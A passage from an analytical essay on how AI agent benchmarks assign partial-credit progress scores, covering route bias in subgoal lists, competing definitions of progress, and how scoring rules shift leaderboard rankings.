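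The method also assumes a single list of stages in a fixed order. Chen and colleagues discarded every recording that didn't contain the complete sequence. If someone folded a shirt well but skipped a stage, the model wasn't trained on it. So SARM solves the problem of fast and slow demonstrations but excludes different routes, much as Ma and colleagues removed the furnace from the ScienceWorld task.

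Within each stage, the label still rises with elapsed time, so a smaller version of the original problem remains. In the 160-second flattening stage, the label has risen halfway after 80 seconds, even if the person spent all that time tugging at the wrong corner. More detailed stages would reduce this error but exclude more ways of doing the task.

### Labelling setbacks

Chen and colleagues also removed recordings with serious mistakes, so the progress labels in their training data never fall. A robot that drops a half-folded shirt has lost progress, but a model trained only on successful recordings may not detect the loss.

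SARM addresses this by rewinding some of the clips during training, a technique borrowed from ReWiND, so that the shirt appears to unfold and the correct label goes down. Rewinding made little difference on recordings of successful folding, but on the 36 robot attempts it raised the number SARM classified correctly from 30 to 35. It takes little extra work and no new annotation. But it can't show the model a situation that never occurred in a successful recording, such as a shirt sliding off the table.

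In 2026, researchers tried labelling setbacks more directly. One approach, which comes with a benchmark called LOOM, gives credit for actions but can revoke it. An agent that threw away the clean egg could lose the credit for washing it. Someone still has to decide, for each task, which actions earn credit and which later events cancel it. An action that nobody thought of earns no credit, so the method can't mark a setback by revoking credit when the agent undoes that action.

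Grana instead uses marked intervals in which the attempt regresses. This can capture a slow loss of progress that can't be traced to a single action. But whether a move is a step backwards depends on the route. An annotator with one order of stages in mind could mark a necessary detour, such as taking B off C in the block puzzle, as regress.

ProgressFlip uses human interventions, the moments when a person steps in to correct a robot. These are an attractive source of labels because people who supervise robots already intervene when something goes wrong. Interventions don't require a written list of stages, but supervisors still have expectations about how the task should go. If every supervisor learned to fold a shirt's sleeves first, they might interrupt a robot that sensibly started with the hem, and the label would wrongly record a setback. Supervisors may also step in late, or for reasons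 unrelated to progress, such as safety or impatience.

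## Does a half-finished task have one correct progress value?

Suppose the kitchen in the egg task has two eggs, one in the fridge and one on the counter. One agent opens the fridge, takes the egg and washes it. Another picks up the egg on the counter and washes it. Both agents are now at the sink with a clean egg and only have to put it in the microwave.

The agent that used the fridge has met three of the four listed subgoals, so it scores 0.75. The agent that used the counter never opened the fridge, so it scores 0.50. If the second subgoal is to take an egg from the fridge, as Ma and colleagues word it, the agent that used the counter scores 0.25.

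The looser text patterns in *AgentBoard* would give both agents 0.75. If an evaluator had instead deleted the fridge from the list, both agents would have met two of three subgoals and scored 0.67. Most people would agree that the two agents deserve the same score, since the same step remains for both, but it is much less clear what that score should be.

Supporters of the four approaches to scoring first disagree on this question. A defender of fixed lists can answer that the correct value is whatever the agreed list gives. Someone who grades only the end state can answer that a clean egg in the agent's hand is no use to a user who wanted it in the microwave. People who want to credit every valid route and people who trust a judge both need the two scores to be equal, but neither approach determines what that score should be.

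The benchmark contains a real pair of tasks with the same problem. In both, the agent must boil orange juice until it becomes a gas. The task that requires the stove in the kitchen has eight subgoals, while the one that requires the blast furnace in the foundry has nine.

| State of the attempt | Stove task | Furnace task |
|---|---|---|
| In the kitchen with the thermometer, juice in the pot | 4/8 = 0.50 | 4/9 = 0.44 |
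| Pot in place, heat on, no reading taken yet | 6/8 = 0.75 | 8/9 = 0.89 |

Each number is defensible for its own task because the instruction specifies the method. If the instruction were only to boil the juice, the pot of juice in the first row would have two progress values. Ma and colleagues explain that a tool such as a thermometer may be in several rooms, which creates several correct routes, and that a single state can have different progress levels on different routes. They therefore rewrote the ScienceWorld tasks to allow only one route.

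### Three meanings of progress

Part of the trouble is that "how far along is this?" can be a question about at least three quantities:

- **Listed share** is the share of subgoals on one written route that the agent has met.
- **Distance** is the fewest steps left to the goal by any valid route.
- **Chance of finishing** is the probability that this particular agent will complete the task if it continues from here.

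Progress measures can disagree completely. Suppose an agent has to boil a liquid, and its subgoal list assumes it will use a stove: fill a pot, put it on the stove, turn on the stove, and boil the liquid. The shortest route from the start takes eight steps. The table gives invented numbers for three states the agent might reach. It shows distance as 1 − *d*/8, where *d* is the number of steps left, to match the scale of the other scores.

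| State | Listed share | Steps left | Distance score | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the blast furnace with a full pot | 0.25 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| Two rooms from the stove with a full pot | 0.25 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| At the stove, which is on, having spilled the liquid | 0.75 | 6 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

The agent beside the furnace has the fewest steps left, but it handles furnaces badly and completes that route only 20% of the time. The agent two rooms from the stove has twice as many steps left but succeeds 90% of the time. The agent that spilled the liquid has the highest share of listed subgoals, because it keeps credit for those it has already met. Steps remaining, success rate and share of subgoals therefore each rank a different state first, even though all three are calculated correctly.

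The best progress measure for an evaluator to use depends on the decision. A developer who wants to know where agents get stuck can learn it from the listed subgoals. A person about to take over the task would care more about the remaining distance to the goal. Someone deciding whether to let the agent continue needs to know its chance of finishing.

*Quantifying the progress of goals in intelligent agents* (Harland, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith, 2022) estimates how complete a goal is from two other quantities, the resources it needs and the effects it should bring about. The agents in the paper store explicit beliefs, goals and plans. Resource use and effects can also diverge, since a delivery robot can use most of its battery without delivering anything.

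### What each definition leaves open

Naming the quantity isn't enough, because each of the three depends on further choices.

The distance to a goal depends on what counts as a step. In one BabyAI example, the agent reads that a red ball is five steps straight ahead. The agent can move forward one square at a time, but Ma and colleagues also let it use the command "go to" with an object's name, so the ball is either several actions away or one. ScienceWorld has an easy mode in which agents can teleport between rooms and every container is already open. This mode shortens most routes, although everything in the lab stays in the same place.

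The progress value also depends on what the agent knows. Suppose the egg is in one of ten closed cupboards and the agent has time to open five. It opens four and finds them all empty.

- Someone who knew where the egg was would have to open one cupboard, both before and after this search, so the distance hasn't changed.
- Someone who didn't know would expect to open 5.5 cupboards at the start and 3.5 now, so the agent has made progress.
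- The chance of finding the egg in time has fallen from 50% to 17%, because six cupboards remain and there is time to open only one.

So the same search can count as no progress, some progress or a setback. This is common in *AgentBoard* because most of its environments hide information from the agent.

The chance of finishing depends on the agent, which makes it hard to use for comparing agents. A model that completes 96% of ALFWorld tasks has an average chance of 0.96 before its first action. An evaluator could instead estimate how likely one fixed reference agent would be to finish from each state, but the scores would then depend on that agent's strengths and weaknesses. The chance also depends on the step limit, as in the cupboard example. Estimating it takes many runs. If an agent finishes from some state 20% of the time, 25 reruns from that state give an estimate with a standard error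 of 8 percentage points, and an evaluator would have to repeat this for every state of interest.

The share of listed subgoals that an agent has completed is the measure that needs the fewest assumptions about the agent, but it depends on which subgoals are listed, how subgoals completed out of order are counted, and whether the agent can lose credit.

A progress label is well defined once researchers have specified the goal, the quantity, and whatever that quantity depends on. Listed share depends on the list and the counting rule. Distance depends on the allowed actions and on what the person or program choosing the route is supposed to know. The chance of finishing depends on the agent, its software and its remaining time. Researchers should also specify whether the label describes the latest state or the best one so far. A score of 0.6 on its own omits nearly all of this information.

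A person or model asked to rate progress from 0 to 1, with no further instruction, may rate any of the three quantities. Two raters could therefore disagree without either being wrong.

### Two labellings of the same frozen juice

ScienceWorld is a useful case because its tasks, which include freezing orange juice, have two sets of labels. *ScienceWorld* (Wang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) gave every task a few required goals that hold whatever method the agent uses. It also added between 2 and 15 optional subgoals, such as turning on the stove, to nudge agents towards standard solutions. Ma and colleagues later replaced these with their own list.

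| Original, required in order | Original, optional | Replacement list |
|---|---|---|
| Focus on the juice | Be in the same place as the juice | Move to the kitchen |
| The juice is liquid | Have the juice alone in a container | Open the freezer |
| The juice is solid | Have the juice in the fridge | Open the fridge |
| | Have the juice in the freezer | Read a temperature on the thermometer |
| | Cool the juice by at least 5°C | See solid orange juice |

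"Focus" is a command an agent uses to declare which object it is working on. It has no physical effect. Wang and colleagues included it because they wanted agents to do the task intentionally, and the original instructions tell the agent to focus first.

Now take an agent that walks to the kitchen, opens the fridge, moves a cup of juice to the freezer, takes its temperature, and runs out of steps while the juice is still liquid. It never used "focus". On the replacement list it has met four subgoals out of five, so it scores 0.80. (The released version of the task adds picking up the thermometer, which would make it 5/6, or 0.83.)

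The original score is much lower. According to Ma and colleagues, the required goals are worth the full 100 points, and an optional subgoal is worth very little, for example 1 point. The required goals count in order, so without "focus" the agent earns none of the 100. At 1 point each, the optional subgoals give it at most 5 points, a score of 0.05.

If the agent had used "focus" at the start, it would have met two of the three required goals, because orange juice is already liquid. Assuming the three goals are worth the same, this would have added about 67 points and brought the score to around 0.7. The command would then have been worth more than everything else the agent did, even though it doesn't cool the juice and is worth nothing on the replacement list.

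Ma and colleagues argue that the original points are too sparse and uneven to show how far an agent got. Finding the juice and putting it in a container are necessary steps, and an agent that manages both deserves more than a couple of points. This is a good criticism, and the replacement list is more useful for telling weak agents apart.

But the low value of the optional subgoals also protects agents that use other methods. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent can melt ice on a stove, over a campfire or by leaving it on a kitchen counter. Some versions of the tasks disable a common device, such as the stove, so that the agent has to find another way. An agent that can't use the stove misses only a one-point bonus, which hardly affects its score. If turning on the stove were worth a fifth of the score, every agent in such a version would lose that fifth, however well it did.

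The original labels therefore avoid most of the ambiguity by giving little credit for the middle of a task. The replacement gives much more, and it can do so because the new instruction names the kitchen, the containers and the appliances. It even tells the agent to monitor the temperature, which nobody needs to do to freeze juice. The thermometer subgoal is fair to agents that received this instruction, but it would be unfair to agents that received the original one. (The pattern for it also accepts almost any reading, so an agent can earn the credit by measuring the juice before cooling it.)

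Neither set of labels approximates the chance of finishing. In one ScienceWorld task, an agent has to find a non-living thing, pick it up and put it in a particular box. A program that chose valid actions at random averaged 0.63 on the original score, while the best trained agent of 2022 averaged 0.56. Wang and colleagues found that most of the trained agents quickly learned most of the task but struggled to pick up the object and move it to the box. A score above one half was evidence that an agent had completed the easy part, but gave little indication of whether it could do the rest.

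### Points and checkpoints in games

Many games keep score, but the score can be a poor measure of progress. *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 25 Infocom text adventures from the 1980s. It describes the games' own points as a weak proxy for advancement, because the designers often used points to reward exploration or make a game worth replaying. A player who explores everything could get hopelessly stuck and still have more points than one who goes straight to the ending and finishes.

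Phan and colleagues replaced the points with checkpoints for essential puzzles and story milestones. An agent's progress in a game is the highest percentage of checkpoints it has completed at any time, and the overall score is the average across games. Using the highest value is easier to defend here than in the kitchen, because the software saves the game after every action and the agent can return to any earlier point. Its best state is therefore still available even if it later makes serious mistakes.

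These checkpoints are much closer to the main story than the old points are. But which puzzles are essential depends on which endings count as finishing, so someone has to choose the endings before listing the puzzles. One of the games, *The Witness*, has as many as 30 possible endings. If any ending counts, there may be very few puzzles that every player has to solve, and the nearest ending may be a bad one. If only the best ending counts, more puzzles become essential, but an agent making good progress toward a different ending appears to be making little.

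*TextQuests* also gives a real example of how conditions change the chance of finishing. Every attempt at a game begins from the same opening, with the same listed share and distance for all agents. GPT-5 went on to average 37.8% of the checkpoints without Infocom's official hint booklets and 70.0% with them, so the opening was much more promising for an agent with the booklets.

*FlashAdventure* (2025), a benchmark of 34 browser games that agents play with a mouse and keyboard, reduces the ambiguity through its choice of games and milestones. It excludes fully open-ended stories. Three of the researchers independently reviewed walkthroughs (recorded or written solutions) and dropped any milestone on which they didn't all agree. For seven simulation games they used the in-game score instead of milestones, which is reasonable if a high score is the aim of the game.

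Requiring agreement makes the list more trustworthy, though three people reading the same walkthrough can easily agree on a milestone that another solution would skip. It also leaves long gaps between milestones. The 27 games with milestones have an average of 6.7 each, and human players needed an average of 1,142 actions to finish a game in the full set. At roughly one milestone per 170 actions, an agent can do a lot of useful work without its score changing.

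### Distances taken from one walkthrough

Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues (2025), in *VideoGameBench*, use walkthroughs both to choose checkpoints and to decide how much each one is worth. They tested agents on ten video games, most of them from the 1990s, as follows:

1. They find a video walkthrough whose description gives the time at which each level or stage begins.
2. They save an image of the screen at each checkpoint.
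3. Software compares these images with every frame of the agent's game to detect which checkpoints it reaches.
4. The score is the time of the furthest checkpoint in the video, as a percentage of the walkthrough.

This method takes little effort, is repeatable, and doesn't need access to the game's internals. But the value of a checkpoint depends on how one person played. If a player spends 10 minutes on the first level and finishes the game in an hour, clearing that level is worth 17%. If a faster player spends 2 minutes on it and finishes in 40 minutes, it is worth 5%. Frame-position labels for robots have the same weakness, although the game method uses the time only at the checkpoints.

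The choice of weights affects the published results. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a single checkpoint, in *Kirby's Dream Land*, worth 4.8% of that game. GPT-4o also scored in only one game, earning 0.9% in *Pokémon Crystal*. Their averages over ten games were 0.48% and 0.09%. Much of that gap probably comes from walkthrough length, since *Pokémon Crystal* is a far longer game.

Zhang and colleagues also describe the scoring a second way, saying that it divides each game's credit equally among its checkpoints. The two rules can give very different values. If the checkpoints in a one-hour walkthrough come at 5, 10, 20 and 60 minutes, an agent that has reached the third scores 0.75 by equal division and 0.33 by time.

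Zhang and colleagues note that a score of 0% means only that an agent didn't reach the first checkpoint, not that it did nothing. In *Kirby's Dream Land*, an agent with 0% could have been anywhere in the first 4.8% of the walkthrough. The researchers checked the attempts by hand and found that the agents had barely left the beginning.

### What checkpoints settle

Even with an agreed list of checkpoints, these benchmarks would score some attempts differently. Suppose a game has five checkpoints, evenly spaced in the walkthrough, and an agent reaches only the first, third and fourth.

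| Counting rule | Benchmark that uses it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Share of checkpoints reached | Phan and colleagues | 0.6 |
| Furthest checkpoint reached | Zhang and colleagues | 0.8 |
| Stop at the first checkpoint missed | *FlashAdventure* | 0.2 |

(*FlashAdventure* uses its rule for milestones that come in sequence. For others, such as finding a number of items, its judge can simply count.)

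If every checkpoint were unavoidable and the order were strict, the three rules would always agree. An agent at the fourth checkpoint would have passed the second, and all three rules would give 0.8. Evaluators can therefore test a list of checkpoints with little extra work by scoring the same attempts under all three rules. Where the scores differ, either the software missed a checkpoint or an agent bypassed one, and a person can review the attempt to find out which.

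If a list passes this test, its checkpoints behave like landmarks with strict orderings, at least on the routes that agents have tried. An agent that has reached the fourth checkpoint is then further through the story than one that has reached only the third, and people who weight the checkpoints differently would still agree on that order. This settles only part of the question, because the order can still fail to match the chance of finishing, as it did for the adventurer who lit the lamp too early.

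The list of checkpoints doesn't specify how much progress lies between them. They could reasonably be weighted equally or by time in a walkthrough, number of actions or difficulty, and nothing in the game makes one weighting better than the others. A progress rate of 0.6 therefore depends on the weighting chosen, and also on the choice of route if some checkpoints are avoidable.

Evaluators can avoid much of this by reporting which checkpoints the agent reached alongside the percentage. "The agent found the trap door but did not open it" doesn't depend on any weights, and readers who care about distance or the chance of finishing can use it to make their own estimate. This works well for a single attempt but is less practical for a leaderboard, where someone has to choose weights to combine hundreds of different tasks into one number.

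## Do progress labels change which agent looks better?

Suppose two equally good agents each complete 40% of their tasks and get equally far when they fail. The only difference is that agent A takes the labelled route in 80% of its attempts and agent B in 30%. A completed task scores 1 by any route, but a failed attempt by an unlabelled route loses 0.25 because it gets no credit for one subgoal in four.

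| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attempts that fail | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Share of those off the labelled route | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Credit lost in each | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Average credit lost over all attempts | 0.030 | 0.105 |

The labels alone put A 7.5 points ahead. This gap is the product of the failure rate (0.6), the difference in route use (0.5) and the credit lost (0.25).

If the failed attempts deserve 0.5 on average, A scores 67.0% and B scores 59.5%. B would have to complete about 51% of its tasks to match A's score. An agent that completes 50% of its tasks could therefore rank below one that completes 40%.

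Labels that miss a route don't bias the comparison if both agents use that route equally often. The gap shrinks as agents improve. It would be 12.5 points if both agents failed every task, and 1.25 points if both failed 10% of them. Route bias is therefore worst on hard tasks, where evaluators most need partial credit. Testing on more tasks doesn't reduce this bias, because it is systematic.

A change in labels or scoring can alter the agents' scores, the size of the leader's lead, or their ranking. A buyer can choose between two agents at the same price from the ranking alone, but needs to know the size of the lead accurately to decide whether a better agent is worth a higher price.

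### GPT-4 and AgentLM in ALFWorld

*AgentBoard* (Ma et al., 2024) includes a clear reversal in ALFWorld, where GPT-4 made more progress but AgentLM-70b completed more tasks. The last column below can be calculated from the other two, because a completed task has a progress rate of 1.

| Model | Progress rate | Success rate | Average progress of failed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.5% | 43.3% | 39% |
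| AgentLM-70b | 58.4% | 50.7% | 16% |
| xLAM-70b | 53.4% | 42.5% | 19% |

GPT-4 scores higher than AgentLM on progress only because its failed attempts received more than twice as much credit. The simplest explanation is that GPT-4 actually got further before failing.

Training may also have affected how AgentLM fails. Its developers trained it on ALFWorld attempts, so it may have learned whole sequences of actions that either fit the task or fail early. xLAM, which was also trained specifically on agent tasks, shows a similar pattern. If AgentLM did learn such sequences, its success rate would be a poor guide to how it handles unfamiliar homes, but that wouldn't make the progress labels wrong.

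Route bias is also possible but seems less likely here. AgentLM learned from ALFWorld attempts, so it would probably take the usual routes more often than GPT-4, and a list based on those routes should have favoured AgentLM.

Chance could explain part of the reversal. *AgentBoard* has 134 ALFWorld tasks, and AgentLM completed about ten more of them than GPT-4. If the attempts were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 6 points, nearly as large as the 7.4-point lead. Another set of 134 tasks could easily have put GPT-4 ahead on both measures. Someone would have to read the failed attempts to tell the other explanations apart.

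Another reversal has a clearer cause. Averaged over all nine environments, CodeLlama-34b scores higher than CodeLlama-13b on progress (30.0% against 25.8%) but lower on success (7.6% against 10.0%). CodeLlama-34b often left out the "finish" command. Progress is the better guide for a developer who can fix that error, but a user who can't fix it is better off comparing the models by success.

### Averaging nine environments

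Ma and colleagues argue that progress separates models better than success does. This is true in the text adventures, where most models completed nothing, but not in WebShop, the simulated online shop. Progress rates there range from 53.6% to 76.5%, and success rates from 10.8% to 39.0%. Fourteen of the nineteen models have progress rates between 71.7% and 76.5%, though their success rates range from 11.6% to 39.0%. CodeLlama-13b completed more than twice as many purchases as Lemur-70b (25.9% against 11.6%), but its progress rate is 6.3 points lower.

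A likely reason is that a roughly suitable product is easy to find and already earns most of the credit.

The headline score in *AgentBoard* is a plain average over the nine environments. WebShop adds about 8 points to almost every model's average, so it does little to separate the models. Scores on ScienceWorld range from 1.1% to 78.8%, a spread over three times as wide as WebShop's, so they affect the ranking far more. People who write labels for an environment therefore affect how much it counts in the ranking, probably without meaning to.

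Averaging also reduces the effect of a bias that occurs in only one environment. A 7.5-point route bias in ALFWorld would move a model's average by 0.8 points. That is enough to swap Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku, which are 0.2 points apart, but not enough to change GPT-4's first place, which it holds by 21 points.

Despite the reversals, the overall rankings by progress and by success are very similar. Their rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical, is 0.97. Eleven of the 171 pairs of models change order, and no model moves more than three places.

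### New rules for the same checks

A much larger collection of results points the same way. Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Messier*, gathered 923,158 records from 30 agent benchmarks. Three of the benchmarks had kept the result of each separate check, so the researchers could score old attempts again without running any agent. They used three rules:

- **All-pass** gives 1 if every check passes and 0 otherwise.
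- **Soft** gives the share of checks that pass.
- **50% threshold** gives 1 if at least half of the checks pass.

HarveyAI-Lab tests agents on legal work, τ²-bench tests them on customer service, and TheAgentCompany simulates office jobs. A near miss is an attempt that passes at least 80% of its checks but not all of them.

| Benchmark | All-pass | Soft | 50% threshold | Near misses | Rank correlation, all-pass and soft |
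|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarveyAI-Lab | 0.2% | 29.3% | 30.3% | 8.2% | 0.975 |
| τ²-bench | 80.0% | 89.2% | 98.5% | 0.0% | 1.000 |
| TheAgentCompany | 15.1% | 34.0% | 35.2% | 1.1% | 0.986 |

Scores can depend heavily on the scoring rule. On HarveyAI-Lab, the same attempts score close to zero under one rule and nearly one-third under another. Each task has about 60 checks, so under the stricter rule, missing one can easily turn good work into a failure. τ²-bench averages only one or two checks per task, which leaves little room for near misses.

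The order of the agents hardly changes. HarveyAI-Lab compares only five agents, and its correlation of 0.975 would result if two of them tied under one rule and the order otherwise stayed the same. One swap between neighbours would have given 0.9. TheAgentCompany has eighteen agents, and about seven swaps between neighbours would produce its correlation of 0.986. Krsteski and colleagues warn that their comparisons include too few agents to generalise from.

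*DMAIC-Bench* (2026) reports similarly stable rankings. Its tasks involve several stages of data analysis, and an agent must also decide whether to continue, stop or change course. The top three agents stayed the same under eleven other ways of combining the parts of the score, including one that gave double weight to whether the agent took the correct route, and no agent moved more than two places. When agents were ranked on route alone, they moved by up to three places and the correlation with the main ranking fell to 0.90. Some movement is reasonable, because an agent can be better at choosing what to do than at doing it.

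Current coding agents also rank in the same order under partial and full credit. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), which tests engineering tasks in unfamiliar code, 83% of Claude Opus 5.5's runs and 78% of GPT-6 Astra's scored at least 0.4, while 26.6% and 23.4% earned full credit. But GPT-6 Astra earned full credit on all five runs for 15 tasks, compared with 9 for Claude, while Claude earned it at least once on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for GPT-6 Astra. The order here therefore depends on whether the user needs an agent to succeed every time or can pick the best of five attempts.

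### Telling close agents apart

If partial credit rarely changes which agent ranks higher, its main benefit may be that it lets evaluators rank agents using fewer tasks. *Offline Preference-Based Trajectory Evaluation* (Diaz, 2026) compared pairs of agents on the same tasks from several benchmarks, including *AgentBoard*, TheAgentCompany and a set of text adventures. The two agents tied 74.9% of the time when scored on success, and 49.7% of the time when scored on the highest progress each reached.

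Rankings were also more repeatable when agents were scored by progress instead of success. Diaz split the tasks into random halves and ranked the agents on each half. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.73 with success and 0.82 with progress. The share of agent pairs with a statistically significant difference was 58% with success and 73% with progress. Success and progress mostly put the agents in the same order, though some agents swapped places.

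These are real advantages, but a biased score can be very repeatable. If a list of subgoals leaves out the blast furnace, it does so in both halves of the tasks, and agents that tend to use furnaces rank too low both times. Diaz also compared pairs of runs by the same model, treating them as different agents, and found no false differences. This is a good check for noise, but both runs tend to take the same routes, so a bias for or against those routes would cancel out. Diaz acknowledges that progress scores are less valid when the subgoals poorly match the user's real aims.

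Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, make the strongest case for graded credit. They argue that benchmarks often stop separating the best agents because of the scoring, not because the tasks are too easy. Their main example is ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests with no perfect answer, only better and worse ones. If beating the median human counts as a pass, five models pass 39 of the 40, and the top ten models are statistically indistinguishable. The contest scores divide the same ten models into three statistically distinguishable tiers.

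Raising the pass threshold doesn't solve the problem, because a single threshold can separate only agents whose ability is close to it. If a pass requires matching the contest winner, 89% of the models released by the end of 2025 score zero on every contest.

Dong and colleagues rescored existing runs on five benchmarks. Each benchmark has a reference for a good result, such as a human's result or an expert's solution. The table shows the number of tiers among the leading models (ten at most, and seven for SWE-fficiency).

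| Benchmark | Pass or fail | Partial credit up to the reference | Credit above the reference too |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| SWE-fficiency (speeding up software) | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| AlgoTune (speeding up algorithms) | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| METR (research and software tasks) | 3 | 3 | not available |
| MLE-bench (machine-learning contests) | 4 | 3 | 3 |

The middle column is the closest to subgoal credit, because it rewards attempts that fall short of the target. Compared with pass or fail, it separates the models better on one benchmark, equally well on three, and slightly worse on one. On ALE-Bench, the improvement comes entirely from results better than the reference. Dong and colleagues got the same three tiers when they rewarded only the margin above the reference.

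This is good evidence for measuring how well an agent finished a job that has a natural measure, such as speed, but much weaker evidence for scoring half-finished jobs. Partial credit can still help when nearly every agent fails, as in the text adventures, but several of these benchmarks test agents that often succeed.

### Leads can shrink while the order stays the same

A judge's instructions, like a list of subgoals, can change one agent's measured lead over another. *Same Executions, Different Gaps* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) used saved attempts at the same 300 tasks by two web agents, one built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the other on Qwen2.5-VL-72B. A judge model assessed the same records under two rules. Under "prediction", it decided whether the agent had probably succeeded. Under "certification", it accepted only successes that the record supported.

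| Judge and screenshots | Claude's lead, prediction | Claude's lead, certification | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, final one | 8.33 | 1.33 | 7.00 (3.67 to 10.50) |
| Astra, up to two more | 7.00 | 3.33 | 3.67 (0.50 to 7.00) |
| Sonnet 4.5, final one | 6.00 | 4.83 | 1.17 (−2.33 to 4.83) |
| Sonnet 4.5, up to two more | 7.17 | 3.83 | 3.33 (0.17 to 6.67) |
| Kimi K2.5, final one | 9.50 | 7.50 | 2.00 (−1.17 to 5.33) |

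Claude stays ahead in every row, but its lead varies from 1.33 to 9.50 points. The large reduction in the first row is partly due to differences in how much evidence the agents left. When Astra could also answer "unresolved", it did so for 23.2% of Claude's attempts and 12.7% of Qwen's. A rule that requires evidence therefore lowers Claude's score more, whether or not those attempts succeeded.

Claude's true lead is 10.67 points based on human experts' verdicts of success, but 0.67 points based on the benchmarks' own automatic checks. A buyer might pay extra for the larger lead but probably not for the smaller one.

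Wang and colleagues also show that correcting two agents' scores can make the measured lead of one over the other less accurate. In one case, the judge underestimated Qwen's success rate by 6.50 points and Claude's by 5.83, so the errors nearly cancelled and the lead was wrong by only 0.67 points. After correction, Qwen's score was 1.52 points too low and Claude's was 5.37 too high. Both scores were closer to the truth, but the lead was now wrong by 6.89 points.

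Repairing a list of subgoals could also change which agent looks better. Suppose the list leaves out two valid routes, and agent A takes one as often as agent B takes the other. Both agents lose the same credit, so the comparison is fair. If the evaluator then adds only A's route, A gains an unfair advantage. Evaluators who add routes should look for them in every agent's attempts, even if only one agent's developer has complained about a missing route.

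### When the order changes

Some ways of combining partial credit do reorder agents. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, studied SWE-fficiency and GSO, which both ask agents to make real software faster. GSO counts a task as a success only if the agent's version is correct and at least as fast as an expert's. SWE-fficiency divides the agent's speedup by the expert's, which gives a ratio *s* for each task, and combines the *N* tasks with a harmonic mean:

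score = *N* / (1/*s₁* + 1/*s₂* + … + 1/*s_N*)

SWE-fficiency has 498 tasks, and the smallest ratio allowed is 0.001. If an agent matched the expert on 497 tasks and got the minimum on the last, its score would be 498 / (497 + 1,000) = 0.33 instead of 1.

This problem also occurs in practice. For the eight systems on both the GSO and SWE-fficiency leaderboards, the worst ten tasks account for 58.5% to 82.8% of the sum that determines the SWE-fficiency score. GPT-5 ranks seventh on GSO and second on SWE-fficiency, and the two leaderboards order 9 of the 28 pairs of systems differently. Some of these differences arise because the leaderboards use different tasks.

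To isolate the effect of the scoring rule, Chen and colleagues kept the SWE-fficiency results and raised the minimum ratio to 0.5, so that no single failure could dominate the score. Six of the eight systems changed rank, and 8 of the 28 pairs reversed. Some of these pairs were nearly tied, such as GPT-5 at 0.157 and Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.155. But Claude Opus 4.5, which had led clearly with 0.225, fell to third. How a benchmark adds up partial credit can therefore matter more than whether it gives partial credit at all. Dong and colleagues found that the official SWE-fficiency score couldn't separate any of seven models, while a pass-or-fail rule separated them into four tiers.

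Reversals between close agents are weaker evidence, because almost any change can cause them. When Dong and colleagues applied stricter tests to the leading entries on SWE-bench Verified, 8 of 18 neighbouring pairs changed order, but deleting the same share of passes at random also reversed about eight. A study that reports reversals after changing labels should make the same comparison with random changes. Without it, readers can't tell whether the new labels corrected the ranking or only added noise.

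Many published rankings are so close that a change in scoring could change their order. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, examined all 45 pairs among the top ten entries on SWE-bench Verified, giving equal weight to each software project. In 39 of those pairs, the difference was either under 2 points or too uncertain to name a winner.

Huang also found that the top-ranked agent depended on the source of the labels. On AgentRewardBench, the collection of web attempts that Wang and colleagues used, human experts ranked Claude 3.7 Sonnet first, while a GPT-4o-mini judge ranked GPT-4o first. The experts' scores for the two agents were only 1.1 points apart, at 33.9% and 32.8%, so a small error could reverse their order.

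### Evidence about routes

Most of these studies change how a benchmark adds up its checks or how strict a judge is, but they don't test what happens when the checks favour one way of doing a task. If a benchmark has no check for the blast furnace, an agent that uses one loses credit under both the soft and the 50% rules. A rank correlation of 0.98 between two scoring rules is therefore not evidence against this kind of bias.

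*Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) describes the nearest real example to the two agents at the start of this section. A public leaderboard had run nine models on airline customer-service tasks with two pieces of agent software, one written for the benchmark and one for general use. The general-purpose software scored 13 points lower. But the grader ran only after a conversation had formally ended, and the general-purpose software often sent a closing message and stopped without triggering that ending. The grader therefore never checked about half of that software's attempts, and the leaderboard recorded them as failures.

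When Liu graded the missing attempts by the benchmark's own rule, the general-purpose software's success rate rose from 30% to 43%, which eliminated the overall gap. Of the 351 possible pairs among the 27 runs, 48 changed order. But the general-purpose software still trailed for seven of the nine models, down from eight, mostly by a few points. Much of the gain came from tasks that an agent can pass by leaving the database unchanged. On tasks that required a change, the rate rose only from 28% to 33%.

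This shows that a grader can create a large lead by favouring one way of working. The fault affected pass-or-fail scores and concerned how agents ended conversations, so it is weak evidence about how often subgoal lists create such leads.

Sahoo and colleagues came closer to testing routes with AgentLens, which compares coding attempts with a graph of successful ones. When they left the scored model's own successes out of the graph, the new ranking of the eight models had a Kendall correlation of 0.86 with the old one, meaning that about 2 of the 28 pairs of models switched order. The effect is small, but the graphs still contained successes by seven other models, many of which probably work in similar ways. A subgoal list based on one person's solution could be considerably less fair.

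AgentLens also shows a larger change in ranking, with a different cause. GPT-4o ranks last of the eight by share of tasks passed but third by the quality of its successful attempts. The quality score covers only successful attempts, so it can differ sharply from the success rate even without route bias.

None of these studies rescored the same half-finished attempts with and without credit for an unlisted route. Such a test would be fairly easy to run. Evaluators could restore the original ScienceWorld instructions, run several agents, and score every attempt twice, once with a list that requires the stove and once with a list that accepts any working heat source. Because both scores come from the same attempts, most of the noise cancels. For the two agents in the opening example, 100 tasks would be enough to measure the 7.5-point bias with a standard error of about 1.5 points.

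## Does a progress score survive being optimised?

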